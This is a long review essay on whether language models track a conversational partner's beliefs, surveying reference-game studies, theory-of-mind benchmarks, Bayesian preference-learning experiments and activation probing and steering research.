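Models seem to use shared history more when they listen than when they speak. In *Context informs pragmatic interpretation in vision–language models* (Tan, Prystawski and colleagues, 2025), four open-weight models read messages from ten human tangram games and chose among twelve figures. Random guessing would be right 8 per cent of the time. The models were Gemma 3 (27 billion parameters), Qwen 2.5 VL (32 billion), Llama 3.2 (11 billion) and the smaller Kimi VL. Tan and colleagues varied which earlier rounds each model saw before interpreting a message.

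| Earlier rounds in the prompt | How the models did |
|---|---|
| None | Slightly above chance |
| The same game, in the original order | Rose to about 80% |
| The same game, shuffled | Generally worse than in the original order |
| The same game, reversed | Better than shuffled |
| The same game, without any rounds about the figure in question | Low |
| Other games | 30–50% |

The right group's games helped the models more than other groups' games did, so the models were using what that group had said about the particular figure, not just learning how the task works. People who read the same transcripts did much better than the models at first and improved less. People and models also found different messages difficult. In the original order, the models' accuracy on individual messages correlated with people's at only 0.10 to 0.27, while two halves of the human sample correlated with each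 other at 0.42.

A simple lookup could produce much of this gain, because the prompt listed the correct letter for every earlier message and each figure kept its letter throughout. A program that found the most similar earlier message and repeated its letter would do well without looking at the figures or modeling the speakers. Vaduguru and colleagues shuffled the pictures for their listener model to block this shortcut. The human readers were at a disadvantage because they learned only whether their own choices were right.

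### People paired with models

Two 2026 studies paired people with models and reached apparently opposite conclusions about whether models coordinate with each other. *LVLMs and Humans Ground Differently in Referential Communication* (Zeng, Li and colleagues, 2026) used photographs of baskets that have no obvious names. In each of four rounds, a director described twelve baskets in order and a matcher arranged them, and the two kept the same roles throughout. The model was GPT-5.2 with its reasoning turned off.

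| Director | Matcher | Pairs | Accuracy over four rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person | Person | 32 | Rose from 80% to over 90% |
| GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.2 | 18 | Fell from 92.2% to 76.6% |
| GPT-5.2 | Person | 17 | Began at 85% and fell by about 15 points per round |
| Person | GPT-5.2 | 22 | Began lowest of the four and didn't improve |

After the first round, the GPT-5.2 directors sometimes described baskets in the wrong order or added new details to a description that had already worked. Some human matchers tried asking questions, then gave up.

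Jones, Lombardi and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs and people both learn to form conventions*, tested GPT-5 and people on a tangram task in which partners swapped roles each turn. Pairs of models improved from 56 to 99 per cent accuracy, overtaking human pairs, who went from 81 to 93. But the models' messages barely shortened, from 58 words to 56, while people's fell from 20 to six. Pairs of one person and one model started at 54 per cent and reached only about 70.

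The GPT-5 pairs started with a low score, which suggests that they did not rely only on descriptions any copy of the model would understand. They had to learn something during the game, but that could have been as simple as repeating a long description and remembering which figure it matched.

In human pairs, a director's description overlapped more with the previous one if that one had succeeded. Jones and colleagues found the same when GPT-5 directed another GPT-5, but no clear effect when it directed a human matcher. In a second experiment, they told GPT-5 to use analogies and make its messages progressively shorter. Its messages to people became as short as human ones and accuracy improved a little, but mixed pairs remained well behind human pairs, so message length evidently wasn't the only problem. They suggest that partners need to see the figures in similar ways from the start, as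 two copies of one model do but a mixed pair may not.

### Does instructed adaptation count as tracking?

Members of both teams then ran a follow-up, *Implicit vs. Explicit Prompting Strategies for LVLMs in Referential Communication* (Zeng, Paige and colleagues, 2026). They used the same baskets and compared two prompts in 40 games between copies of GPT-5.2 or GPT-5.5. The implicit prompt called for concise but informative messages, while the explicit prompt required the shortest possible descriptions and, after a few rounds, only one or two words.

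With the implicit prompt, GPT-5.2 pairs used 1,251 words per round and GPT-5.5 pairs used 710, and both counts fell only modestly over the game. The explicit prompt cut these counts by 62.8 per cent for GPT-5.2 and 75.6 per cent for GPT-5.5. GPT-5.5 settled on labels such as "rect picnic" and "bunny red eye", reused them exactly, and kept its accuracy at 97.5 per cent. GPT-5.2's accuracy was down to 92.5 per cent in the last round, and some of its short labels may have fitted more than one basket.

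The follow-up also casts doubt on the earlier fall in accuracy, much of which probably came from the set-up. In the original basket study, the models could reread old messages but could no longer see the pictures they referred to. The follow-up restored the pictures and made other corrections, and accuracy stayed high under both prompts. In the original study's extra games, GPT-5.2 with reasoning turned on ended at 92 to 100 per cent accuracy, though there were only one or two games per setting.

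Zeng and colleagues conclude that models can shorten their descriptions when a prompt tells them to, but fail to infer from a general principle that they should. They acknowledge that their prompts also differed in other ways, including output format and rules for interaction. The implicit prompt listed many kinds of visual detail to mention and told the director to encourage confirmation before moving on, so some of the wordiness may have come from following these instructions.

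A speaker told to shorten its descriptions can still track its partner, just as a doctor told to keep explanations short can still notice when a patient is lost and say more. But shortening shows tracking only if the speaker does it because this partner has understood, and a director could satisfy the explicit prompt just by counting rounds. GPT-5.5 already used only about five words per basket in the first round, before the partners had any shared history.

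There is some evidence that a model can adapt to whether its partner understood it. When GPT-5 was told to be brief and use analogies, its descriptions in Jones and colleagues' mixed pairs overlapped more with earlier descriptions that had succeeded than with ones that had failed. People show a similar sensitivity to success, but this is only modest evidence of it in GPT-5, because figures that are hard to identify may also be hard to describe consistently. The follow-up's version of the prompt also tells the director to write more if the partner keeps getting it wrong, so a model could show this sensitivity by following instructions.

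Changing the matcher, as in the 1992 experiment, would be a more telling test. A program could keep the director's whole history in its prompt and tell it that a new matcher has taken over. A director that tracks its partner should go back to a fuller description, while one that simply shortens its descriptions on a schedule would still say "rect picnic". None of these experiments with model directors included such a change.

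## Can language models report a partner's changing beliefs, and do they act on them?

A director with a new matcher has to realize that the matcher doesn't know the old labels, and then act on that by going back to fuller descriptions. A model would get the same score in a reference game whichever step it failed at.

Suppose Alex asks a restaurant for a table tonight, and Ben, the manager, tells him he needs to book a day ahead. A model in Ben's place can have any one of three abilities without the others. It might be able to say that Alex now believes he needs to book a day ahead, recall that he earlier believed he could book for the same day, or choose a reply that suits his situation, such as offering him a table tomorrow.

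When a model chooses badly, two checks help show whether it lacked the right information about its partner's beliefs or failed to use it. A researcher can state the partner's actual beliefs in the prompt. If the model still chooses badly, missing information wasn't the only problem. The researcher can also ask the model what its partner believes and let a formula choose an action from the answer. If the formula chooses better than the model, the model had information it didn't use.

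### Current and earlier beliefs

Alex and Ben come from *Dynamic Theory of Mind as a Temporal Memory Problem* (Nguyen, Phan and Gonzalez, 2026), which tests the first two abilities with conversations in which beliefs change at known turns. A language model writes a scenario with a list of planned changes, each giving the turn (the fourth or later), the person, the old belief and the new one. Llama 3 70B then plays both people, and before each utterance it writes a thought that the other person can't see. At the planned turn, the program prompts the speaker to adopt the new belief and signal the change with a phrase such as "Actually" or "I just realized". Another model call checks that the change took place.

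Six models answered 5,794 multiple-choice questions about these conversations, each with four options. Three kinds of question concern the change itself:

| Model | What does Alex believe now? | What did he believe before? | When did it change? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 71.3% | 40.9% | 76.1% |
| Mistral Large (February 2024) | 65.7% | 40.0% | 75.1% |
| Ministral 14B | 64.9% | 30.0% | 77.8% |
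| GPT-4o-mini | 68.5% | 27.6% | 75.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 57.9% | 12.1% | 47.2% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 55.0% | 15.6% | 53.6% |
| Average | 63.9% | 27.7% | 67.5% |

A model guessing at the earlier belief would be right 25 per cent of the time. The two smallest models did much worse, so something must have drawn them to a wrong answer, probably the new belief, which is one of the options in the sample question. Nguyen and colleagues compare this to recency and interference in human memory, where new information makes older information harder to recall. But the models didn't have to remember the conversation as a person would, because it was in their prompts.

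These failures of knowledge may be less serious for a speaker than they look. A Bayesian speaker replaces its estimate of the listener's beliefs at every turn, so it could still choose the right words even though it would fail the question about earlier beliefs. The earlier belief matters when the partner has already acted on it. If Alex invited guests for tonight before he called, a good manager would remember why he invited them and suggest that he let them know.

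The high scores for spotting the change are also weaker evidence than they seem, because a model could find the right turn by looking for the word "Actually". Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge that such phrases may give models a cue, and leave removing them to later work. The study also has no human scores for comparison, and all six models are small or old by the standards of late 2026.

### Writing down everyone's beliefs

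*LLMs and their Limited Theory of Mind* (Kowalyshyn and Scheutz, 2025) used six recordings of real dialogues, with 1,142 utterances. In each dialogue, a searcher walks through a building while a director guides her remotely, using an incomplete map. After every utterance, o3-mini, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemma had to write down each person's beliefs, goals and commitments from the transcript alone. Two people did the same, then repeated the task with video from the searcher's headcam. The annotations they made with video served as the correct answers.

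A language model compared each set of notes with the video version and listed the discrepancies. It also made many mistakes, as a manual check of the first dialogue showed:

| Notes by | Discrepancies listed | Of these, unsupported beliefs | Share of listed discrepancies that were real (first dialogue) |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 1,238 | 645 | 88% |
| Gemma | 1,265 | 446 | 79% |
| People without video | 1,577 | 233 | 52% |
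| Claude Sonnet 4 | 3,396 | 1,510 | 73% |

An unsupported belief is one that the video version neither confirms nor contradicts. On the raw counts, people did worse than o3-mini and Gemma. But if the error rates from the first dialogue held for the other five, people would rank first instead of third, with about 830 real discrepancies, compared with 1,000 for Gemma, 1,080 for o3-mini and 2,460 for Claude. Both rankings are uncertain because each model judged its own notes, Claude judged the human ones, and nobody counted the discrepancies that the judges missed.

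Some of the errors are excusable, since a transcript can't show what the searcher sees but never mentions. The definition of a "belief contradiction" is also odd, because it covers notes in which the searcher and the director hold opposing beliefs. Two people with different information often do, and tracking their beliefs requires recording this correctly. The clearest result is that the models, Claude most of all, added beliefs that nothing in the conversation supported, which people did much less often. This is a failure to identify what the speakers believe, and the task didn't ask anyone to act on the notes.

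### Predicting a partner and responding to one

Riemer, Ashktorab and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, argue that most tests of theory of mind in language models measure the wrong thing. They distinguish literal theory of mind, the ability to predict what others will do, from functional theory of mind, the ability to adapt one's own behaviour to them. Testers can usually assume that a person who predicts a partner well will also use the prediction, but Riemer and colleagues think this assumption fails for language models. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, calls the difference between predicting and adapting a "knowing-doing gap".

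They measure literal theory of mind by how far the predicted actions are from the partner's real ones. For functional theory of mind they use regret, the reward that a player misses by not responding to this partner in the best way:

$$\Delta = \sum_{t=1}^{T}\big(r_t^{*} - r_t\big)$$

$r_t^{*}$ is the reward at step $t$ for the best response to this partner, and $r_t$ is the reward the player got.

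Their simplest test is 100 rounds of rock, paper, scissors against a partner who always makes the same move. A win earns 1 point, a tie 0 and a loss −1. If the partner always plays rock, the best response is paper, which earns 1 point per round. Random play earns 0 on average, so its regret is 1 per round.

| Player | Partner's moves predicted | Regret per round | Regret if it had acted on its predictions |
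|---|---|---|---|
| Simple learning program with a table | 97.4% | 0.083 | 0.039 |
| Llama 2 70B Chat | 92.1% | 0.857 | 0.119 |
| Mixtral 8x7B Instruct | 96.7% | 0.542 | 0.050 |
| DeepSeek-R1 distilled 32B | 63.7% | 0.074 | 0.544 |

Llama 2 correctly predicted the partner's move more than 90% of the time but played little better than at random. The last column shows the results of the second check described above, in which a formula chooses the best reply to each prediction. These results show that Llama 2 and Mixtral had the information but didn't use it.

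Riemer and colleagues also tried the first check. They told Llama 3 70B the partner's next move, so it had nothing to infer about the partner. Its regret was still 0.238, or 0.153 when the prompt stressed maximizing the reward. Removing the record of earlier rounds from that second prompt raised the regret to 1.275, worse than random play, although the prompt still contained the partner's next move. The model must have been relying on what had worked in earlier rounds and making little use of the partner's move.

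This is strong evidence of a failure to use information, but it's less clear that the failure involves understanding other minds. Removing the payoff table should have made the game harder, but it lowered regret from 0.153 to 0.103. Riemer and colleagues suspect trouble with reasoning over long prompts, which could cause poor play even when a model understands its opponent.

The high prediction scores may also have little to do with theory of mind. A program that continues text will naturally produce another "rock" after fifty in a row. When the researchers phrased the prediction task as a question, Mixtral's accuracy fell from 96.7 to 59.6 per cent.

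DeepSeek-R1, which was trained to reason at length before answering, shows the opposite pattern. It predicted poorly but played almost perfectly with a fixed partner. Its regret rose to 0.906 when the partner reacted to its moves.

### From a state of mind to the next words

*DialToM* (Yadav, Achananuparp and colleagues, 2026) looks for a similar gap in real conversations from counselling, emotional support and requests for charity donations. In one task, a model reads an excerpt and picks the correct description of a speaker's belief, desire, intention, emotion, knowledge or trust from four options. In the other, the model gets the correct descriptions of all six but no dialogue, and picks which of four continuations fits.

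| Model | Identifies the mental state | Picks the continuation |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 98–99% | 80–87% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 92–97% | 20–38% |
| GPT-5 | 93–95% | 15–17% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 97–99% | 10–12% |
| GPT-4.1 | 93–94% | 6–13% |

The ranges cover the three kinds of conversation. Since the second task supplies the mental states, a wrong answer can't come from misjudging them. Yadav and colleagues conclude that most models can infer mental states but can't use them to forecast a conversation.

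GPT-5 scored below the 25 per cent expected from random choice, though, and nine of the other models scored below it, or close to it, on all three kinds of conversation. Scores so far below chance suggest that something about the wrong options led the models to choose them. GPT-4o wrote those options to resemble the correct one closely, and a continuation written to sound plausible may seem to fit a tidy profile better than what a person went on to say. When Yadav and colleagues took the wrong options from unrelated conversations instead, GPT-5 scored between 62 and 95 per cent, so the models could evidently use some information from a profile, though perhaps only the topic.

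A professional counsellor answered 20 of the counselling items and got them all right, so the task is solvable. An expert who is also one of the paper's authors got 16 of the same 20 right, as did Gemini 3 Pro. These items had passed a filter that removed nearly half of the forecasting questions, mostly because human checkers disagreed about them.

Gemini 3 Pro's reasoning also helped weaker models. Mistral 24B's score on the counselling items rose from 6 to 60 per cent when it read Gemini's reasoning before answering, but only to 7 per cent when it read GPT-5's. The researchers hid direct references to the options but left in the arguments for ruling options out, so Mistral's gain may simply have come from inferring Gemini's answer.

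Yadav and colleagues call the second task a test of functional theory of mind, but by Riemer and colleagues' definitions it tests literal theory of mind. The model predicts what two other people will say and never has to choose its own words for a listener. Most of these models failed to work out the consequences of a belief, an ability that lies between naming the belief and acting on it.

### Learning a user's preferences over five rounds

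*Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Qiu, Sha and colleagues, 2025) provides the clearest comparison with an ideal listener. An assistant recommends one of three flights to a simulated user, who then reveals which one she prefers. The flights differ in departure time, duration, number of stops and price. The user has a weight of −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 or 1 for each feature, which gives 624 possible users, excluding the one whose weights are all 0.

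The ideal learner first treats all 624 sets of weights as equally likely. If a user chooses a quick direct flight for $750 over a slow one for $100, the learner rules out every set that would have favoured the cheap flight. It then averages the remaining sets and recommends whichever new flight scores highest. This is the same update rule as in the multi-turn models.

After each round, Qiu and colleagues tested the assistant on 100 new sets of flights. Guessing would be right a third of the time.

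| Assistant | After one round | After five rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Ideal Bayesian learner | 58% | 81% |
| Llama 3 70B | 45% | 58% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 45% | 51% |
| People (48 of the users) | 39% | 47% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 40% | 42% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 37% | 37% |
| Gemma 2 9B, trained on correct answers | 50% | 61% |
| Gemma 2 9B, trained on the ideal learner's guesses | 57% | 76% |

Most of the untrained models improved little after the first round, even when they were given 30 rounds or told to reason step by step. In *Teaching LLMs to reason like Bayesians*, a later account of the work, van Steenkiste and Linzen (2026) explain that untrained models often fall back on simple assumptions, such as that everyone wants the cheapest flight.

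That assumption works well with real people. When 500 human participants chose the flights, the untrained models did well after one round but did not improve after that. A test that used typical users and reported only a final score would have made these models look as if they had learned each person's preferences.

The last two rows of the table compare two kinds of training, each on 6,240 example conversations. A model learns more from an ideal learner's guesses, many of them wrong, than from the right answers. A likely reason is that the ideal learner's guess always follows from the evidence so far, while the right answer in the first round depends on preferences the user hasn't revealed yet, so the model can't learn how to work it out from the conversation.

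The training also carried over to other tasks. It raised Gemma's accuracy after five rounds from 37 to 66 per cent for hotels and from 54 to 73 per cent for real products in a simulated online shop. The model is therefore unlikely to have only memorized the 624 users, all of whom appeared in its training data.

Qiu and colleagues then asked the models directly about the user's preferences, such as how much she cared about price on a scale of 1 to 5, and used the ideal learner's formula to turn the answers into recommendations. For the untrained models, these recommendations were generally better than the models' own, and the two matched less than half the time, so the models were not using some of the information they could report. Their reports were also less accurate than they could have been, since training made Gemma's and Llama's much more accurate. The human participants showed a similar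 mismatch between what they said about the user and what they recommended.

The two kinds of training seem to affect these failures differently. In *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs*, Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues (2026) measured how often the trained Gemma models agreed with the ideal learner. The model trained on the learner's guesses agreed 84 per cent of the time, and the model trained on correct answers agreed 69 per cent of the time. Applying the formula to beliefs read from inside each network raised agreement to 86 per cent for the first model and 78 per cent for the second, so the model trained on correct answers left more of its information unused.

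### Choosing what to say from an estimated belief

Another remedy is to estimate the partner's beliefs outside the language model and use them to decide what it should talk about. Li, Li and colleagues (2025), in *BEDA*, built a system that starts with a fixed list of statements about the situation. A small trained network, BERT, reads the dialogue and estimates two probabilities for each statement $E$: that it is true, and that the partner knows it, written $K_B E$. The system then selects statements that meet one of two pairs of conditions:

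$$\text{Alignment: } P(E) \ge 1-\epsilon \ \text{ and } \ P(K_B E) \ge 1-\epsilon$$
$$\text{Adversarial: } P(E) \ge 1-\epsilon \ \text{ and } \ P(\neg K_B E) \ge 1-\epsilon$$

The small number $\epsilon$ sets how much doubt the system allows. A language model with no further training writes an utterance based on the selected statements.

In the adversarial game, a homeowner tries to mislead a burglar about which container holds a valuable object. In the cooperative game, two players compare lists of friends to find the one they have in common. The estimator was right about 89 per cent of the time in the adversarial game and 90 per cent in the cooperative game.

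| Game and language model | No belief estimate | Random beliefs | BEDA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burglar, GPT-4.1-nano | 52.7% | 59.3% | 73.3% |
| Burglar, Qwen 2.5 14B | 80.2% | 80.9% | 92.7% |
| Burglar, average of seven models | 56.9% | 58.8% | 68.3% |
| Friends, GPT-3.5 | 10.7% | 14.3% | 41.1% |
| Friends, GPT-4 | 75.0% | 75.1% | 82.5% |
| Friends, GPT-4o-mini | 68.8% | 33.3% | 70.4% |
| Friends, Qwen 2.5 7B | 33.3% | 15.9% | 31.9% |
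| Friends, Qwen 2.5 14B | 55.7% | 41.1% | 64.1% |

The random-belief control is useful because it gives the language model the same kind of hints with scrambled content. In the burglar game, random beliefs barely helped, while accurate ones added about ten points, so the content of the beliefs mattered. In the friends game, random beliefs often lowered scores, so the comparison with no beliefs is more informative. By that comparison, BEDA gained 9.3 points on average, but only 4.0 excluding GPT-3.5, and it slightly lowered the smaller Qwen model's score.

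An older system called MindDial puts all the estimated beliefs into the prompt without selecting among them. With GPT-4 it found the mutual friend 76.0 per cent of the time, hardly more than the 75.1 per cent it managed with random beliefs. Li and colleagues infer that a system needs a rule for using beliefs as well as a way to estimate them. In a third task, a negotiation over camping supplies, BEDA used both rules and reached better deals than the alternatives with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, though its estimator was right only 74 per cent of the time.

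The two rules don't correspond well to cooperation and deception. A true utterance that the partner doesn't know counts as adversarial, although a helpful speaker would normally choose it. Alignment includes utterances that the partner certainly knows, which have an information gain of zero. Two players who strictly obeyed the alignment rule could never tell each other about their private lists. In the published example, the BEDA players do describe friends from their own lists, so the improvement in the friends game probably comes from keeping the conversation focused on useful attributes rather than from the rule as written.

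BEDA is good evidence that a program built around a language model can track a partner's beliefs and benefit from doing so. In these games the researchers supplied the list of statements by hand, which would be much harder for an ordinary conversation.

### Asking when uncertain

A speaker's estimate of her listener improves a lot if the listener says when something is unclear, as Nina did with "Have a car?" To do this, a listener has to recognize its own uncertainty and then act on it. Ali, Sieker and colleagues (2026), in *Reference Games as a Testbed for the Alignment of Model Uncertainty*, tested both steps with descriptions that people had written for one of three coloured grids. A model first picked a grid five times, and its confidence was the share of picks that agreed. In a second run, the prompt told it to ask a question if it was uncertain.

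| Model (481 descriptions) | Accuracy without questions | Confidence | How often it asked | Original accuracy on the items where it asked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 91% | 99% | 13% | 71% |
| Qwen2.5-VL 72B | 77% | 91% | 24% | 78% |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 53% | 88% | 0% | – |

GPT-5-mini mostly asked questions about descriptions that it had often got wrong. It asked about 17 per cent of the harder sets of grids but only 6 per cent of the easiest. Its confidence on the items it asked about, measured by the agreement between its repeated picks, was still 96 per cent, so this measure must have missed some of the uncertainty that its questions reflected.

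The larger Qwen model asked about easy and hard grids equally often. On this sample, it was as likely to ask about items it had been getting right as about any others. On the full set of nearly 12,000 descriptions, it tended to ask about harder items, with 63 per cent accuracy on those it asked about, against 71 per cent overall. The smaller Qwen model was wrong almost half the time and never asked. Both were confident in many of their wrong answers, which suggests that they failed to detect their own uncertainty.

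One of the researchers then answered all 116 questions from the larger Qwen model. Only 42 per cent of the questions were relevant to the choice, and many were as general as asking which grid the speaker meant. When a question didn't help, she gave a clearer description instead. The model's accuracy on these items fell from 78 to 74 per cent, a difference of four items, while its confidence rose from 87 to 90. The model now had the information it needed in its prompt, so most of its remaining errors were failures to use it.

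## Does a language model represent others' beliefs internally, and do these affect its output?

Researchers test whether a model estimates its partner's beliefs by examining its activations, the numbers the network computes between input and output. The model's answers alone can't show whether it does. Outside researchers can examine activations only in models whose weights they can download, so the studies below use older and mostly smaller models than the best of late 2026.

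### Probes and interventions

A probe is a simple classifier trained on a model's activations. Suppose a model plays Ben, the restaurant manager, in 1,000 conversations. In half of them Alex has understood that he must book a day ahead, and in the other half he still thinks he can come tonight. A researcher records the activations just before Ben's reply and weights them so that their sum is high when Alex has understood and low when he hasn't. If the sum correctly classifies 90 per cent of new conversations, the researcher can use the probe to read Alex's belief from the activations.

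Ben's reply may still not depend on that belief. For example, Alex might write "Oh, I see" whenever he has understood. The network carries information about recent words forward for many purposes, so the probe could detect that phrase even if Ben repeats the booking rule no matter what Alex writes.

An intervention tests whether the model uses this information by changing the activations and observing the output. The researcher takes a conversation in which Alex hasn't understood and pushes the activations in the direction that the probe associates with understanding. If Ben now offers a table for tomorrow instead of explaining the rule, activations in that direction affect the reply. If nothing changes, the model may not use the information, or it may use it in a form the probe missed. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) similarly notes that a probe using a weighted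 sum can miss information that a more complex classifier would find.

### What Noor believes about the milk

Zhu, Zhang and Wang (2024), in *Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others*, used both methods on short stories from the BigToM collection. In one story, a barista named Noor fills a pitcher with oat milk and a coworker swaps it for almond milk. Noor sees the swap in only one of two versions. The story ends with a statement that the pitcher contains oat milk, or that it contains almond milk.

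Zhu and colleagues trained two probes on each attention head of Mistral-7B-Instruct. Attention heads are the parts of the network that move information between words. One probe predicted whether the statement was true, and the other predicted whether Noor would believe it. Probes on many heads could tell whether the statement was true. Probes on most heads could not tell whether Noor would believe it, but those on a group of heads in the middle layers were right more than 80 per cent of the time.

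The design rules out the simplest shortcuts. A probe that used only the fact that Noor missed the swap, or only the fact that the statement mentions oat milk, would have a 50 per cent chance of being right about whether she believes the statement, so it has to combine the two.

Next, Zhu and colleagues shifted the activations of the most informative attention heads in various directions while the model answered two-option questions about what characters believed. They also tested DeepSeek-7B-Chat. Each cell gives three percentages of stories the model answered correctly, first when the character saw the change, then when the character missed it, and finally in both versions.

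| Direction of the push | Mistral-7B | DeepSeek-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 95 / 33 / 31 | 73 / 47 / 37 |
| Random | 97 / 33 / 32 | 72 / 49 / 40 |
| "The character believes this" | 96 / 30 / 29 | 73 / 50 / 42 |
| "The character believes this, but it is false" | 85 / 66 / 58 | 63 / 74 / 38 |

The probe in the third row reads a belief, but the direction it found doesn't drive the answer. Pushing along that direction had little more effect than a random push. Zhu and colleagues suspect that a stronger signal about the truth overpowered it. The direction in the last row separates the character's belief from reality, and pushing along it nearly doubled the share of stories for which Mistral got both versions right.

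The result for DeepSeek is much weaker. Its score for getting both versions right rose by one point, less than with a random push. It did better when the character missed the change, but worse when the character saw it. The share of stories with exactly one version right rose from 46 to 61 per cent, as we'd expect if the model increasingly gave the same answer to both versions. The push seems to have favoured one answer without making DeepSeek more sensitive to what the character saw.

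Steering Mistral along this direction also helped on another task, predicting what uninformed characters would do. Accuracy rose from 30 to 40 per cent, compared with 31 per cent for a random direction.

### How fragile are the probes?

*Benchmarking Mental State Representations in Language Models* (Bortoletto, Ruhdorfer and colleagues, 2024) extended the probing to Llama-2 and Pythia models with 70 million to 70 billion parameters. Probes identified characters' beliefs more accurately in larger models, and fine-tuning improved accuracy even more. A probe on the largest model has over 16,000 parameters, so it could memorize its training examples. The researchers therefore trained new probes on a small number of summary measurements of the activations, and these kept most of the accuracy.

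They then changed the prompts by adding ten random tokens, an irrelevant statement from another story, a note that the statement referred to the end of the story, or a sentence giving the character's initial belief. The probes' accuracy was sensitive even to the last two additions, which should have helped.

In a later paper, *Brittle Minds, Fixable Activations* (2025), Bortoletto, Ruhdorfer and colleagues added control tasks, which test how much of a probe's success comes from the probe's ability to learn. They concluded that the belief representations have real structure but are brittle, and that editing activations can correct wrong answers. The brittleness matters for dialogue because the wording around a belief changes at every turn.

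### The lookback mechanism

Probing or steering a model's activations reveals little about how it arrives at its answer. *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (Prakash, Shapira and colleagues, 2025) traces the steps in Llama-3-70B-Instruct, using simple stories. For example, Bob fills a bottle with beer, then Carla fills a cup with coffee, and the model is asked what Carla believes the cup contains. The prompt explains that characters know only what they do or observe, and that the answer is otherwise "unknown".

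The model has 80 layers, and the computation runs roughly as follows:

1. The network marks each character, container and drink by its order in the story. Bob, the bottle and beer are first, while Carla, the cup and coffee are second. The marks for characters and containers appear in layers 20 to 34.
2. At the word "coffee", it stores copies of the marks for Carla and the cup beside coffee's own mark, which links the three. It does the same for Bob, the bottle and beer. These links appear in layers 33 to 38.
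3. When the question names Carla and the cup, the network copies their marks to the last position in the prompt, where the answer will begin.
4. Attention compares these copies with the ones stored at each drink. They match at "coffee", so the network retrieves coffee's mark, which means "second drink". The last position holds this mark from layer 34 to layer 52.
5. Between layers 52 and 56, the network uses "second drink" to find the word itself and retrieves "coffee".

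Prakash and colleagues call each retrieval a lookback. The model places one copy of a mark with the information to be retrieved and another at the later token that will retrieve it.

To test this account, the researchers ran the model on two stories and copied activations from the second run into the first. The correct answer to the original story was "coffee", the second drink. The other story reversed the order of the characters and containers and used new drinks, so its answer was "tea", the first drink. Copying the activations at the last position after layer 56 changed the answer to "tea" in all 80 cases. Copying them between layers 34 and 52 changed it to "beer", which is the first drink in the original story and doesn't appear in the other one. The copied activations must therefore have carried something like "first drink", which the model then looked up in the original story.

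In a further experiment, the researchers swapped the marks on the characters and containers. This swap alone should not change the answer, because both halves of the ticket change together, and it did not reliably do so. When the researchers also held the activations at the drinks fixed, so that only one half changed, the model gave the other drink. This is much stronger evidence than a probe's accuracy, because the account predicts which wrong answer should appear and when.

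If the story adds that Bob can observe Carla, the model should also credit him with knowing about the coffee. Prakash and colleagues found a third lookback for this. The model gives the sentence about who can see whom its own mark, then uses that mark at later words to retrieve information about the person observed. Copying activations from a story in which Bob could see Carla changed the model's answer from "unknown" to the name of the drink. In layers 24 to 31, this worked only when they changed the activations for both the visibility sentence and the later words, again suggesting that the marks in the two places must match. They think the retrieved information is Carla's mark but haven't established this.

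Llama-3.1-405B and Qwen2.5-14B use the same mechanism. The experiments cover only stories that the models answered correctly, so they don't explain the models' mistakes. None of the three models consistently answered questions about who could see whom when the stories had three characters. Llama-3-70B seemed to follow similar steps on the BigToM stories, but it encoded the information in different directions, so a probe or intervention built for one set of stories may fail on another.

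The restaurant stories also contain no false beliefs, because each container is filled once and a character either knows its contents or doesn't. The BigToM stories do include false beliefs, but Prakash and colleagues call their evidence from those stories preliminary.

The same mechanisms might also be used for things that have nothing to do with minds. *Language Models Solve a Classic Theory-of-Mind Task Using Domain-General Mechanisms* (2026) attributes success on such a task to a general ability to detect divergence. *On Emergent Social World Models* (2026) uses stories about outdated photographs as controls because these photographs diverge from reality just as false beliefs do. A general mechanism would be enough for tracking a listener if it retrieved what the listener believes and the model used this to choose its words.

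### A chatbot's estimate of its user

In *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI*, Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024) examined what Llama-2-Chat-13B represents about its user, rather than about story characters who never talk to it. They had language models write thousands of conversations with users of a given age, gender, education or socioeconomic status, and trained two kinds of probe on them. For the reading probes, they added an unfinished sentence such as "I think the age of this user is" and recorded the activations at the end of that sentence. For the control probes, they used the activations at the end of the user's last message, where the model is about to reply.

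They then pushed the activations towards opposite traits, such as older adult and adolescent, while the model answered 30 questions per trait (for example, how to style one's hair for a formal event). GPT-4 had to match each answer to its trait, and guessing would be right half the time.

| | Age | Gender | Education | Socioeconomic status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading probe, accuracy | 98% | 94% | 96% | 97% |
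| Reading probe, successful pushes | 90% | 80% | 87% | 93% |
| Control probe, accuracy | 96% | 91% | 93% | 95% |
| Control probe, successful pushes | 100% | 93% | 100% | 97% |

The reading probes were better at identifying every trait but worse at changing the answers, so the direction that best reveals a trait isn't necessarily the one that most affects the output. Some of the changes were substantial. For example, the chatbot first suggested both direct and connecting flights to Hawaii, but after a push towards low socioeconomic status it claimed there were no direct flights.

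Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, trained a classifier on the words of the same conversations, without using the model's activations. It was right 92 to 98 per cent of the time, about as often as the reading probes, and no control probe was more accurate. Language models had written the conversations to reveal the users' traits, so almost any representation of the words would also reveal those traits. Garg concludes that the probes' scores neither establish nor rule out an internal model of the user.

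This doesn't affect the results of the pushes, which show that the answers depend on these directions. But those results don't show that the model normally uses the directions to hold an accurate estimate of its user. Chen and colleagues offer some informal evidence that the model uses them. One man kept getting suggestions for dresses while the dashboard of probe readings listed him as female, and they saw similar cases several times.

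They also report that the readings for 19 real users became more accurate as the conversations went on, reaching 78 per cent after six turns, averaged over age, gender and education. That figure is weak evidence of tracking because the users were so alike. All 19 had at least a college degree, 11 were women, and 17 were between 18 and 34. If the other two were under 65, a program that always guessed "adult, college-educated, female" would have been right 86 per cent of the time.

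### From stories and fixed traits to a listener's changing beliefs

Alex's idea that he can come tonight is a belief that changes when he learns the rule, unlike a user's age, which is a trait that stays fixed during a conversation. No study from 2026 appears to have probed or altered a model's representation of a partner's changing beliefs over several turns.

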